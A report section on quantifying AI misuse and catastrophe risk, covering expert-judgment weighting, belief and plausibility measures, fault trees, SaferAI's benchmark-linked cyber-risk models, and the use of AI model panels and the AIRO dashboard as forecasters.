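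The same data suggest that collecting ranges matters more than weighting the experts. Cooke and colleagues compared several ways of predicting a single value. Averaging the experts' middle values typically produced 1.65 times the error of the best weighted method, and 1.46 times the error of averaging their full distributions with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the experts' uncertainty, and weighting added only about another 13%. On the salmonella question, averaging the middle values gave 533, while both ways of combining the distributions gave results close to 200.

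Others have found less benefit. Robert Clemen, who first asked whether the model works on new questions, left out one test question at a time in 14 studies. Performance weighting did better in nine of them, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against weighting. For example, one expert might give a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast of heads rises to 68%. The analyst then grades this forecast on the missing tail, to which it gives only 32%.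 The objection is sound, but it also shows how much the weights can depend on a single question. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one split of the questions, and seven of them had weights that ranged from 0% to 100% across the splits.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts are just luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, giving each imaginary expert a random mixture of real experts' answers. If only luck separated the experts, the real panels would have resembled the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffles, whereas luck alone would produce two or three such studies. Some experts are therefore better than others, at least across the questions in one session.

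Cooke and colleagues go too far in concluding that this also refutes equal weighting. Equal weights can still be the safer choice if experts really differ but ten questions measure those differences poorly. Bolger and Rowe argue similarly that nobody has a reliable and valid way to measure the expertise on which the weights should depend. In his reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Cooke objects that they ignored a large public record of expert performance, though he and his co-authors produced much of the analysis of that record. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues take a middle position. They found no guarantee that performance weights would improve the result, and thought the main benefit was checking the final combination, whichever weights it used.

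Weights also cannot correct mistakes that the whole panel shares. Nane and Cooke recorded where the true answers fell in each expert's distribution in the ice-sheet study. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in these positions, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. On some questions, nearly all the experts erred in the same direction.

### Test questions for AI risk

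Researchers have already applied the classical model to subjects close to AI misuse. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, list panels on terrorism, political violence and the doses at which bioterror agents harm people. Each panel answered 10 to 21 test questions.

Cooke and colleagues advise organisers to describe the experiment that would answer the real question, even if nobody can run it, then look for similar unpublished measurements. For AI-assisted biological attacks, the experts could have predicted the results of the 2025 laboratory trial with beginners before its release. An organiser could also ask how many hours a team of testers took to defeat a new safeguard, or how many of 100 disguised orders for dangerous genetic material were filled by suppliers. Developers and government evaluators have many such unpublished results.

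Each question tests only one kind of knowledge. The virologists' poor forecasts of the laboratory trial show that expertise in a subject does not guarantee good estimates of what beginners can do in it. Someone who is good at predicting safeguard failures may know little about how many people want to cause an epidemic. A risk estimate that depends on both would need two sets of test questions and perhaps two sets of weights.

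This would be practical for cyberattacks, fraud and some parts of biological risk. For permanent loss of human control, organisers could test experts' predictions of how AI systems behave in controlled experiments, but they could not test whether the experts can judge what would happen outside those experiments.

Whoever selects the questions can influence the result, because a few questions can decide which experts get the most weight. A developer that takes all the questions from its own tests could favour experts who know its systems or share its assumptions. An independent evaluator should choose the questions and also fix the scoring rule in advance. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) applied five measures of calibration to 6,864 expert estimates and found that the measures behaved differently.

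Forecasting tournaments use a simpler form of weighting when they select superforecasters. Colson and Cooke remark that in one project this amounted to giving 98% of the participants a weight of zero. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) finds that small crowds of proven forecasters do well across different forecasting systems.

### Belief and Plausibility

Even a well-weighted probability does not show how much the experts know. In a May 2026 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn recommends adding two measures, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

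The one visible star on Lohn's half-seen die gives a Belief of 1/6, and the two visible blanks leave a Plausibility of 4/6. Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to one:

[certainty for, certainty against, ignorance] = [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]

Belief is the support for a claim, and Plausibility is that support plus whatever is left uncommitted to either side. Support for and support against a claim need not add up to one. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a suspect, the accusation supports guilt to degree 0.8. The other 0.2 is the chance that the witness is unreliable and should be ignored, which is not evidence of innocence.

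Two experts who both put the risk of extinction at 25% may mean different things. One might hold [0.25, 0.75, 0], claiming to know everything relevant, while the other holds [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], claiming to know almost nothing. Plausibility is 0.25 for the first and 0.997 for the second. Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned group of 2023 could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, despite a 250-fold difference in probability. They would then have disagreed only about the evidence against it and the extent of their ignorance. Nobody asked either group for these numbers, however, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest different levels of Belief.

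Lohn converts the three numbers into a probability by dividing the certainty for an outcome by the total certainty for and against it. This gives 1/3 for the die and 25% for the nearly ignorant expert. The conversion assumes that the missing evidence would resemble the small amount already seen. If an analyst instead split the ignorance equally between for and against, the nearly ignorant expert's probability would be almost 50%.

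### Two experts at 15% and 20%

Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain that a catastrophe will happen. An analyst first has to decide what the experts mean by the remaining 85% and 80%. If they mean ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, and combining their judgments as independent sources gives a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1.

The remaining 85% and 80% might instead be certainty that no catastrophe will happen. The analyst then multiplies the experts' figures:

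- both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- both oppose it: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- they conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Logarithmic pooling, which again takes the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 0.17.

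Lohn also considers an analyst who regards both experts as only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies their certainties by 0.3 and counts the remaining 0.7 as ignorance. The full set of results is:

| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| The remainder is certainty against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
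| The remainder is certainty against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The remainder is certainty against | Logarithmic pooling | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Experts are 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Experts are 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Experts are 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Dempster's 0.042 is lower than either expert's figure because the rule assumes they have separate evidence. Each has found reasons to think a catastrophe unlikely, and two independent sets of reasons are stronger than one. If the experts have read the same articles, the rule counts the same reasons twice. Logarithmic pooling avoids this by treating their figures as two readings of the same evidence, so its answer lies between the two. Yager's rule also assumes separate evidence, but treats conflict between the experts as a sign that something is unknown.

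Most people who estimate AI risk have read much of the same research and seen one another's figures. Logarithmic pooling therefore seems to fit their situation better than Dempster's rule, though experts with access to different unpublished tests may have some separate evidence.

Even if the experts' evidence is separate, the combined estimate depends on the probability they started from. Dempster's rule in effect starts from a 50% chance of catastrophe, so it treats estimates of 15% and 20% as evidence against one and combines them to give 4%. Suppose instead that both experts started at 1%, and separate discoveries raised their estimates to 15% and 20%. Each discovery is strong evidence for a catastrophe, and combining them by Bayes' theorem gives 81%. An analyst who knows only the final estimates cannot tell whether 4% or 81% is the better answer.

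### Plain ranges

An expert can express ignorance more simply by giving a lowest and a highest probability. For the die, the range is 1/6 to 4/6, the same as Belief and Plausibility. The two methods can differ when an analyst combines conflicting estimates. For the experts who gave 15% and 20%, a plain range is 15% to 20%, while Dempster's rule gives a figure outside that range and Yager's rule gives 3% to 32%. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability.

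Plain ranges are easier to explain, and nobody has to choose a rule for combining the estimates. But a range of 0.38% to 25% could come from three confident experts who disagree or from one expert who is very unsure. The regulator might examine the experts' reasons in the first case and pay for research in the second. Publishing each expert's own range would show which case applies.

A full probability distribution contains more detail than a range, but the detail may be invented. If an expert says only "between 1% and 10%", treating every value as equally likely gives a mean of 5.5%. Treating equal proportional steps as equally likely, so that 1% to 2% has the same chance as 5% to 10%, gives a mean of 3.9%. Lohn prefers not to assume a distribution that the evidence does not support.

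### Objections to Belief and Plausibility

Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can produce paradoxes. The best known comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Suppose two experts investigate an AI accident. One is 99% sure that hackers caused it and gives 1% to a hardware fault. The other is 99% sure that a software bug caused it and also gives 1% to a hardware fault. Dempster's rule discards everything on which they conflict and gives a hardware fault 100%. Yager's rule avoids this but assigns 99.99% to ignorance.

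Dempster's rule can give misleading results for larger panels even when everyone agrees. If ten experts each hold [0.2, 0.8, 0], the rule reduces the 0.2 to about one in a million. That would be right if the experts had all started at 50% and each had separate evidence, but it would be absurd if all ten had read the same report.

Lohn notes that analysts have much more practice estimating probabilities, so their Belief and Plausibility figures may be less accurate. However, an expert's reliability may be easier to judge than the truth of the expert's claim. A track record would be hard to build, since someone who gives every event a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1 can never be wrong. Cooke and colleagues want analysts to express uncertainty as subjective probability, which is testable, rather than as imprecision or degrees of possibility.

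Lohn's practical recommendation does not depend on the combination rules. Policymakers would still ask for a probability, but would also ask separately how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and that it won't. These extra questions take little effort and could expose a 25% estimate that rests on almost no evidence.

A wide range can extend to both sides of a limit, so the answers may still not tell a regulator what to do. Lohn suggests that high Plausibility could justify more aggressive policy, but Plausibility is highest for dangers that nobody has studied. A regulator who relied on it alone would therefore restrict a technology most when they knew least about it. Using only Belief would mean ignoring every new danger until there was evidence for it.

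## Building a risk estimate from smaller judgements

Most of the panels described so far answered a single question about the chance of a catastrophe. Their members must have thought about who might cause it, what those people would need to achieve and what might stop them, but a single figure doesn't show these judgements. An analyst can instead ask about each of these separately and calculate the overall risk from the answers. The calculation is easy, but small errors in the answers, or a wrong assumption about how they are connected, can change the result greatly.

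### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers use two kinds of diagram for this work. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose an AI system recommends the wrong dose of a medicine. A software filter catches 90% of such errors, and a pharmacist catches 80% of those that the filter misses. The branch that ends with the patient taking the wrong dose has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%.

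A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes. The patient takes the wrong dose only if the AI recommends it and both checks fail. The AI might recommend it because the patient's record is out of date or because it misreads a correct record. When several events must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. When any one of several causes is enough, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each is absent and subtracts the result from one. If the two causes have probabilities of 1% and 2% per prescription, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 2.98%. Multiplying this by the 2% of wrong recommendations that get past both checks gives about six wrong doses per 10,000 prescriptions.

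The 1975 American study of reactor accidents was the first to use both diagrams on a large scale, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The diagrams work best when analysts can list in advance how a system might fail. That is hard with general-purpose AI, because people use it for many kinds of tasks and its errors can look like correct answers.

Trees can also mislead when one cause affects several branches. Suppose the analyst based the pharmacist's 80% on her record with all kinds of errors. If the pharmacist checks doses with the same software the filter uses, she will probably catch less than 80% of the errors the filter misses.

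### Five steps at 30%

Imagine a harm that requires five steps, each with a 30% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption | Chance that all five steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Each step 30%, independent | 0.24% |
| Each step 33%, independent | 0.39% |
| Each step 50%, independent | 3.1% |
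| First step 30%, each later step 60% once the previous ones have succeeded | 3.9% |
| Each step 30%, but all succeed or fail together | 30% |

Few experts could justify choosing 30% over 33% for the probability of a single step, yet using 33% for each of five steps raises the overall probability by about 60%. If an expert says 30% for every step when the right answer is 50%, the overall estimate is about thirteen times too low. Dependence between steps can matter even more. The steps might all depend on one thing, such as whether a criminal group is competent, and the overall probability is then over a hundred times what it would be if the steps were independent, even though each step still has a 30% chance.

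The usual remedy is to ask experts for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the right overall probability whether or not the steps are independent. But a group that has completed three difficult steps is probably more capable than average, so an expert who imagines an average group at every step will give answers that are too low. Touzet and colleagues observe that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependence between steps.

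### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has developed a detailed version of this approach. Murray and colleagues set out its six steps in 2025. The first is to choose scenarios. Even short lists of attackers, targets and types of cyberattack gave 560 combinations, so the researchers kept a few that were common, realistic and likely to change with AI.

The second step is to divide each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate:

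expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

If 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 0.24% chance of succeeding and causing $1 million of damage, the expected harm is $4.8 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the expected harm would rise about fivefold.

The analyst then splits the chance of success into steps, much as in a fault tree. Murray and colleagues stop splitting once an expert can estimate a step or good data exist for the whole step.

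The third step is to set a baseline, the risk if attackers got no useful help from AI. SaferAI takes it from incident reports, case studies and other historical data, and asks a specialist to review it. To test this review, the researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one specialist, who objected to all three. This suggests he was paying attention, but one person's success at spotting planted errors is weak evidence that the other nine figures were right.

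The fourth step is to choose measures of what AI can do. SaferAI uses benchmarks because anyone can rerun them cheaply on a new model. Trials that compare people working with and without AI would be more direct, but they are expensive and their results soon go out of date.

In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmark to the risk. They consider an AI system that can reliably solve one particular task but nothing harder, and estimate what each factor in the scenario would be if attackers had that system. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, following the IDEA protocol. An analyst can then look up a new model's benchmark result and read off an estimate without reconvening the panel.

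The last step combines the answers. An expert's best guess and range become a curve showing how likely each value is. For probabilities, SaferAI uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it uses a related curve whose average is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

A curve that runs from 10 to 90 attackers and peaks at the expert's best guess of 20 has a mean of 30, so the long upper tail raises the estimate well above that guess.

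A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, it picks an expert, draws one value from each of that expert's curves and multiplies the values. The results show how unsure the panel is about the average yearly harm, but not how bad an exceptional year could be. Murray and colleagues expect to underestimate the total where rare disasters cause much of the damage.

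### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI first tested the link between benchmarks and risk on a single step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group would succeed in developing malicious software. They used five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity puzzles whose difficulty is measured by the time the fastest human team needed to solve them. For the five chosen, that time ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours.

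The researchers invited 20 experts, seven of whom answered every question, and later excluded two experts who had misread the questions. The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes per puzzle for reading, estimating, discussing and revising. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI, an estimate by professional forecasters in another study. They estimated 30–35% with the AI models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

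Much of the uncertainty came from a split between the two discussion groups. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them greatly. The other thought the puzzles were tidy, isolated problems, unlike the messy work of a real operation. The organisers had told both groups exactly what the AI could do, so the groups disagreed only about what this meant outside the test. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of the same kind would not settle this disagreement.

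The workshop's design may also have shaped the results. The experts saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. The organisers did not specify how well the target was defended or how much time the criminals had.

An increase from 25% to 35% at one step would raise the total by 40% if AI helped with only that step. If AI gave the same help with all five steps of a chain, the total would rise more than fivefold. A panel that studies only one step cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

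### Nine models of cyber risk

In December 2025, SaferAI published complete models of nine scenarios, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Covering one scenario in full required 50 estimates per person, each with a range and reasons, so the specialists worked on only one, ransomware attacks on small companies. AI models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the other eight.

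In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline. AI able to solve every benchmark task raised it considerably further. In some scenarios the increase came mostly from more attackers or attempts, and in others it came mostly from a higher chance of success or greater damage.

Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could hinder a skilled attacker. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. This removed some of the high values and lowered the mean, so part of the apparent fall may come from the shape of the ranges.

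The largest rise with October 2025 models was in the email fraud scenario. This is plausible, but neither of the study's two benchmarks tests skill at deceiving people, so the estimate depends on a guess about how well a system that solves technical puzzles would write a convincing message.

The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third of its size, and another gave the same answer for every task. Experts did not consistently give wider ranges when their best guesses were far from everyone else's. The correlation between this distance and the width of the range averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

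On the ransomware scenario, the human panel estimated a much larger increase in risk than the simulated panel did, with a gap that could exceed tenfold. Nobody knows which estimate was closer to the true risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and suggest using the models to compare risks and set priorities.

### When the mean and the median part

*Dissolving AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) applies the same kind of simulation to a six-step argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that AI systems seeking power could cause a catastrophe. Bates points out that when people are unsure about every step, most combinations of their answers give a low total risk. A few combinations, in which every step is likely, give a very high risk and pull the mean far above the median.

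The ratio of the mean to the median grows with each step added to the chain. Suppose an analyst thinks a step's probability is equally likely to be 5%, 20% or 80%. The median is 20% and the mean is 35%, or 1.75 times as high. For a chain of five such steps, with the uncertainty about each one independent, the median is 0.032% and the mean is 0.53%, or about 16 times as high.

Now suppose the uncertainties are perfectly correlated, so that all five steps are at 5%, all are at 20% or all are at 80%. The median is still 0.032%, but the mean rises from 0.53% to 10.9%. Against a limit of 1%, the median and the first mean would look acceptable and the second mean would not, although all three figures come from the same ranges. It therefore matters that SaferAI's simulation draws a whole set of answers from one expert at a time. Combining one expert's answer for the first step with another's for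 the second would break up the sets in which every answer is high, and this would usually lower the mean.

The human estimates for ransomware show the same skew. Fewer than a quarter of the simulated results were as high as their mean.

Expected harm depends on the mean, but the median is also informative when the two are far apart. In the example where the steps go together, there is a two-in-three chance that the risk is negligible and a one-in-three chance that it is about 33%. Research that could establish which is true would be very valuable, but a reader given only the mean or only the median could not tell that.

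### Networks and bands

A Bayesian network can represent some of the connections that a simple chain leaves out. It is a diagram in which each box represents something uncertain, such as the skill of an AI system or the strength of a defence, and each arrow shows that one thing affects the probability of another. SaferAI uses a simple network in which each step depends on the previous one and on a benchmark result. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose fuller networks that would also include defences and estimate how close an AI system is to an intolerable level of risk.

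Suppose a model is equally likely to be strong, giving each of five steps a 50% chance of success, or weak, giving each a 10% chance. Each step then has a 30% chance of success on average, but the chance that all five succeed is 1.6%, more than six times the 0.24% we would get by treating the steps as independent. If tests show that the model is strong, the network's estimate that all five succeed rises to 3.1%.

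Networks can also combine opinions with data. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a set of imaginary cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. An estimate of 30% with a weight of ten cases counts as three successes in ten. If 20 real tests then produce 12 successes, the combined estimate is 15 out of 30, or 50%. The weight is also a judgement, and a weight of 100 cases would have given 35%.

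More detailed networks need many more judgements. A box with five arrows leading into it, each from a box with three possible states, needs probabilities for 243 combinations. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot easily represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with AI-assisted phishing but do not propose a definitive threshold.

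Another method gives up some precision in return for wider coverage. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start with an AI system's characteristics instead of a few chosen attacks. Assessors go through its capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forwards from these characteristics to possible harms and backwards from harms to causes, recording their reasons as they go. For likelihood, the method suggests

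P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The assessors report broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of exact figures. This better reflects how weak the evidence is, but errors still compound. If each band covered a factor of ten, the 0.24% and 3.1% from the five-step example would fall in neighbouring bands, and the 30% for steps that succeed or fail together would fall in the next band up. Murray and colleagues also worry that the search could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

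### Whether smaller questions give better answers

A narrower question is often easier to answer well. A specialist may know how often companies detect intruders but have no useful opinion on the total damage AI will do. Writing the steps down also shows where people disagree. The Cybench pilot traced its two groups' dispute to the value of puzzles as evidence, a question researchers can investigate. Estimates of total risk alone would have shown only that the groups differed.

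Breaking up a question can also discard knowledge. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that an expert asked whether a capable state could break into a network can draw on everything they know about such operations, including routes that nobody would think to list. If a harm has three independent routes, each with a 0.24% chance, the total is 0.73%. An analyst who thinks of only one route would report a third of the risk. Experts may also imagine different versions of each step, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen.

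Participants in the 2026 workshop doubted that current data justify very complex models. According to Jackson and colleagues, who include the developers of all the methods described here, greater detail may give a false sense of accuracy because the results become very sensitive to poorly supported assumptions. The number of pairs of factors that might be related also grows quickly, from ten pairs with five factors to 45 with ten. Most current models assume the factors are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified because AI abilities tend to improve together.

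The workshop also concluded that many current methods in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways AI could do harm. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that a system is safe. However, SaferAI's cyber models also assume that attackers can get round every safeguard and that defenders do not adapt. Both assumptions raise the estimates, so the totals are lower bounds only if any overestimate of the included scenarios is no larger than the risk from the missing ones.

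Nobody can check a model of an unprecedented catastrophe against past outcomes, so the workshop favoured sensitivity analysis as a partial substitute. The analyst changes one input at a time and sees how far the result moves. An error in that input does little harm if the result hardly moves, but a single published figure would be misleading if it swings widely. SaferAI found that no one factor accounted for most of the uncertainty in its nine models, so better data on any single factor would not have made the totals precise. A stable result can still be wrong, because sensitivity analysis cannot reveal a step or scenario that the analyst left out.

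Researchers can also test parts of a model, which the workshop called partial validation. A trial comparing people working with and without AI can check the estimate for one step, as the 2025 laboratory trial with beginners could have done for a model of biological risk. One of SaferAI's models implies that when AI can solve all of BountyBench, the second benchmark in its study, a common type of ransomware attack will increase enough for security companies to notice. If these attacks did not increase, that would be strong evidence against the model. An increase would be harder to interpret, because AI, defences and criminal habits are all changing at once.

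Workshop participants expected the field to need several models with different assumptions. Two models' estimates of yearly damage might differ by a factor of ten, yet both could show that one safeguard would prevent more harm than another. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such agreement on rankings may matter more for decisions than the accuracy of the totals. This is reasonable for a government deciding which defence to pay for first, but a regulator enforcing a rule that forbids risks above 1% needs the total. Agreement on rankings is also weak evidence if the models share a mistake. For example, two teams might measure AI's abilities with Cybench and wrongly assume that its puzzles predict real attacks. That error could lead both teams to rank the same safeguard first.

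## Using AI models as the estimators

SaferAI found enough specialists for only one of its nine cyber scenarios, so it used AI models in place of experts for the other eight. Researchers have since tried to determine how reliable such estimates are. The Forecasting Research Institute now also publishes AI-generated estimates of catastrophic risk.

### How a panel of models works

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, adapted the Delphi method so that language models can run all of it. The organiser writes a briefing with the evidence human experts would get, and gives it to five copies of one model, each with a different role. For cyber risk, the roles include a network defender, a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. As in a human Delphi study, the copies estimate separately, read an anonymous summary and then revise, but another copy of the model writes the summary.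 The panel's answer is the mean of the estimates from the last round.

Copies of one model with identical instructions tend to give nearly identical answers, so the copies are given different roles, but the roles add little variety. On SaferAI's ransomware questions, different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same role on two different models differed by 4.8. After mediation, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Five roles on one model are therefore more like one expert answering five times than like five experts. Lorenz and Fritz advise judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, because the final spread is too narrow.

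### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true answers to the risk questions, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested their panels on the success rates of AI agents in three sets of cybersecurity tasks. They hid one result at a time and asked panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 to estimate it from the rest. The correlation between estimated and actual rates was between 0.87 and 0.95. On one set, BountyBench, using the average for each type of task as the estimate gave 0.79, so much of the panels' accuracy there required no expertise. Most estimates were also close to the actual rates, which a high correlation does not guarantee.

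The models may have memorized some answers, because Cybench came out before their training data ended. Lorenz and Fritz doubt that memorization explains the result, because the correlation on Cybench was near zero when they hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, and above 0.85 when they restored the names. But hiding the names would also have kept a model from reproducing memorized scores. The other two sets appeared after the training data ended, so they provide better evidence.

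### Comparisons with human panels

In SaferAI's Cybench pilot, the estimates of two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Estimates from GPT-5.1's panel differed from the higher group's by only 5.0 points, which Lorenz and Fritz present as closer agreement than the two human groups had with each other. The panel must therefore have differed from the lower group by at least 11.6 points. The human groups had disagreed about whether solving puzzles is good evidence about real attacks, and the model's agreement with one group does not settle that question.

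On the ransomware scenario, the model panels came close to the human medians for probabilities but not for quantities such as the number of attackers. They also put the average ransom far too low. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was only about the size of the payment, but four of each model's five panellists started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human medians. Rerunning a human panel would have taken weeks. However, the error was conspicuous because there were human answers to compare against. A regulator using only models might have missed it, since both models made the same mistake.

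The third comparison used a study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 with high warming, both model panels gave about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Across all three studies, the models' estimates were close to the human ones when the briefing supplied a nearby baseline and further from them when the models had to extrapolate, which is almost entirely what estimating AI catastrophe requires.

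### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs LEAP, launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of AI-generated risk estimates. Its models run weekly. According to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The models have no assigned roles and do not discuss their answers. AIRO publishes each model's forecast and the median.

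The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the estimates from 10 September for a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of humanity. LEAP's experts had answered a similar question in May and June:

| | AIRO | LEAP experts | LEAP experts, assuming rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 5% |
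| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, the AI models' estimates were higher than the experts' estimates, even those that assumed rapid progress. AIRO's estimate for the next 12 months was 0.01%. AIRO also covers smaller harms, such as epidemics and cyber incidents, which count if they reach a threshold for either deaths or economic damage.

AIRO's conditional forecasts estimate how risk depends on AI progress. Each model first predicts what the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, will be in six months. It then estimates the risk if the score turns out higher or lower. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.67%.

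The median depends heavily on which models are in the group. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Their median estimate for 2050 was 6%, with Opus 5 the lowest at 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra the highest at 7.5%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two estimates must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. If one of those models had given the same estimate as Opus 5, the median would have been between 3% and 4.5%. AIRO selects the highest-scoring models, so the group will change as companies release new ones. A new model could then raise the median sharply even if the actual danger had not increased.

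### How good the models are at forecasting

The case for taking AIRO seriously rests largely on ForecastBench, the same institute's benchmark comparing AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead. By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on the platform questions. The institute could not statistically distinguish the overall accuracy of that system, or of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, from that of the superforecasters.

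Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and mostly alone, whereas they normally work in teams and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges that the old baseline is a weakness and has planned a new round.

ForecastBench also shows participants the current market price on platform questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the price unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, came closest.

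On the benchmark's scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and copying the market price scores 70.9. The benchmark's basic models, which lack search tools, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. AIRO's models can search the web, so they should do better than the basic models did without a price, but they have no reliable market price to use when estimating the risk that civilisation will end.

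Metaculus avoids both problems by recruiting professional forecasters each season and hiding their answers from the bots. In spring 2026, a team of ten professionals faced the ten best bots on 99 questions. The bots' average score against them was −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero is a tie. A year earlier it had been −20. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Four of the ten professionals were still ahead of every bot. Pooling all 274 bots gave a much worse score, −12.08, so a larger panel of models is not necessarily better.

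### From ordinary questions to rare harms

These results make it reasonable to use AI forecasts for questions about the next few months, but they are less informative about AIRO's main figures. Metaculus's spring questions resolved within five months and covered topics such as Tesla's deliveries, while AIRO forecasts as far ahead as 2100. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* think AI is strong where data are plentiful and weaker on geopolitical questions with little data. Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score, whether people or AI models make them.

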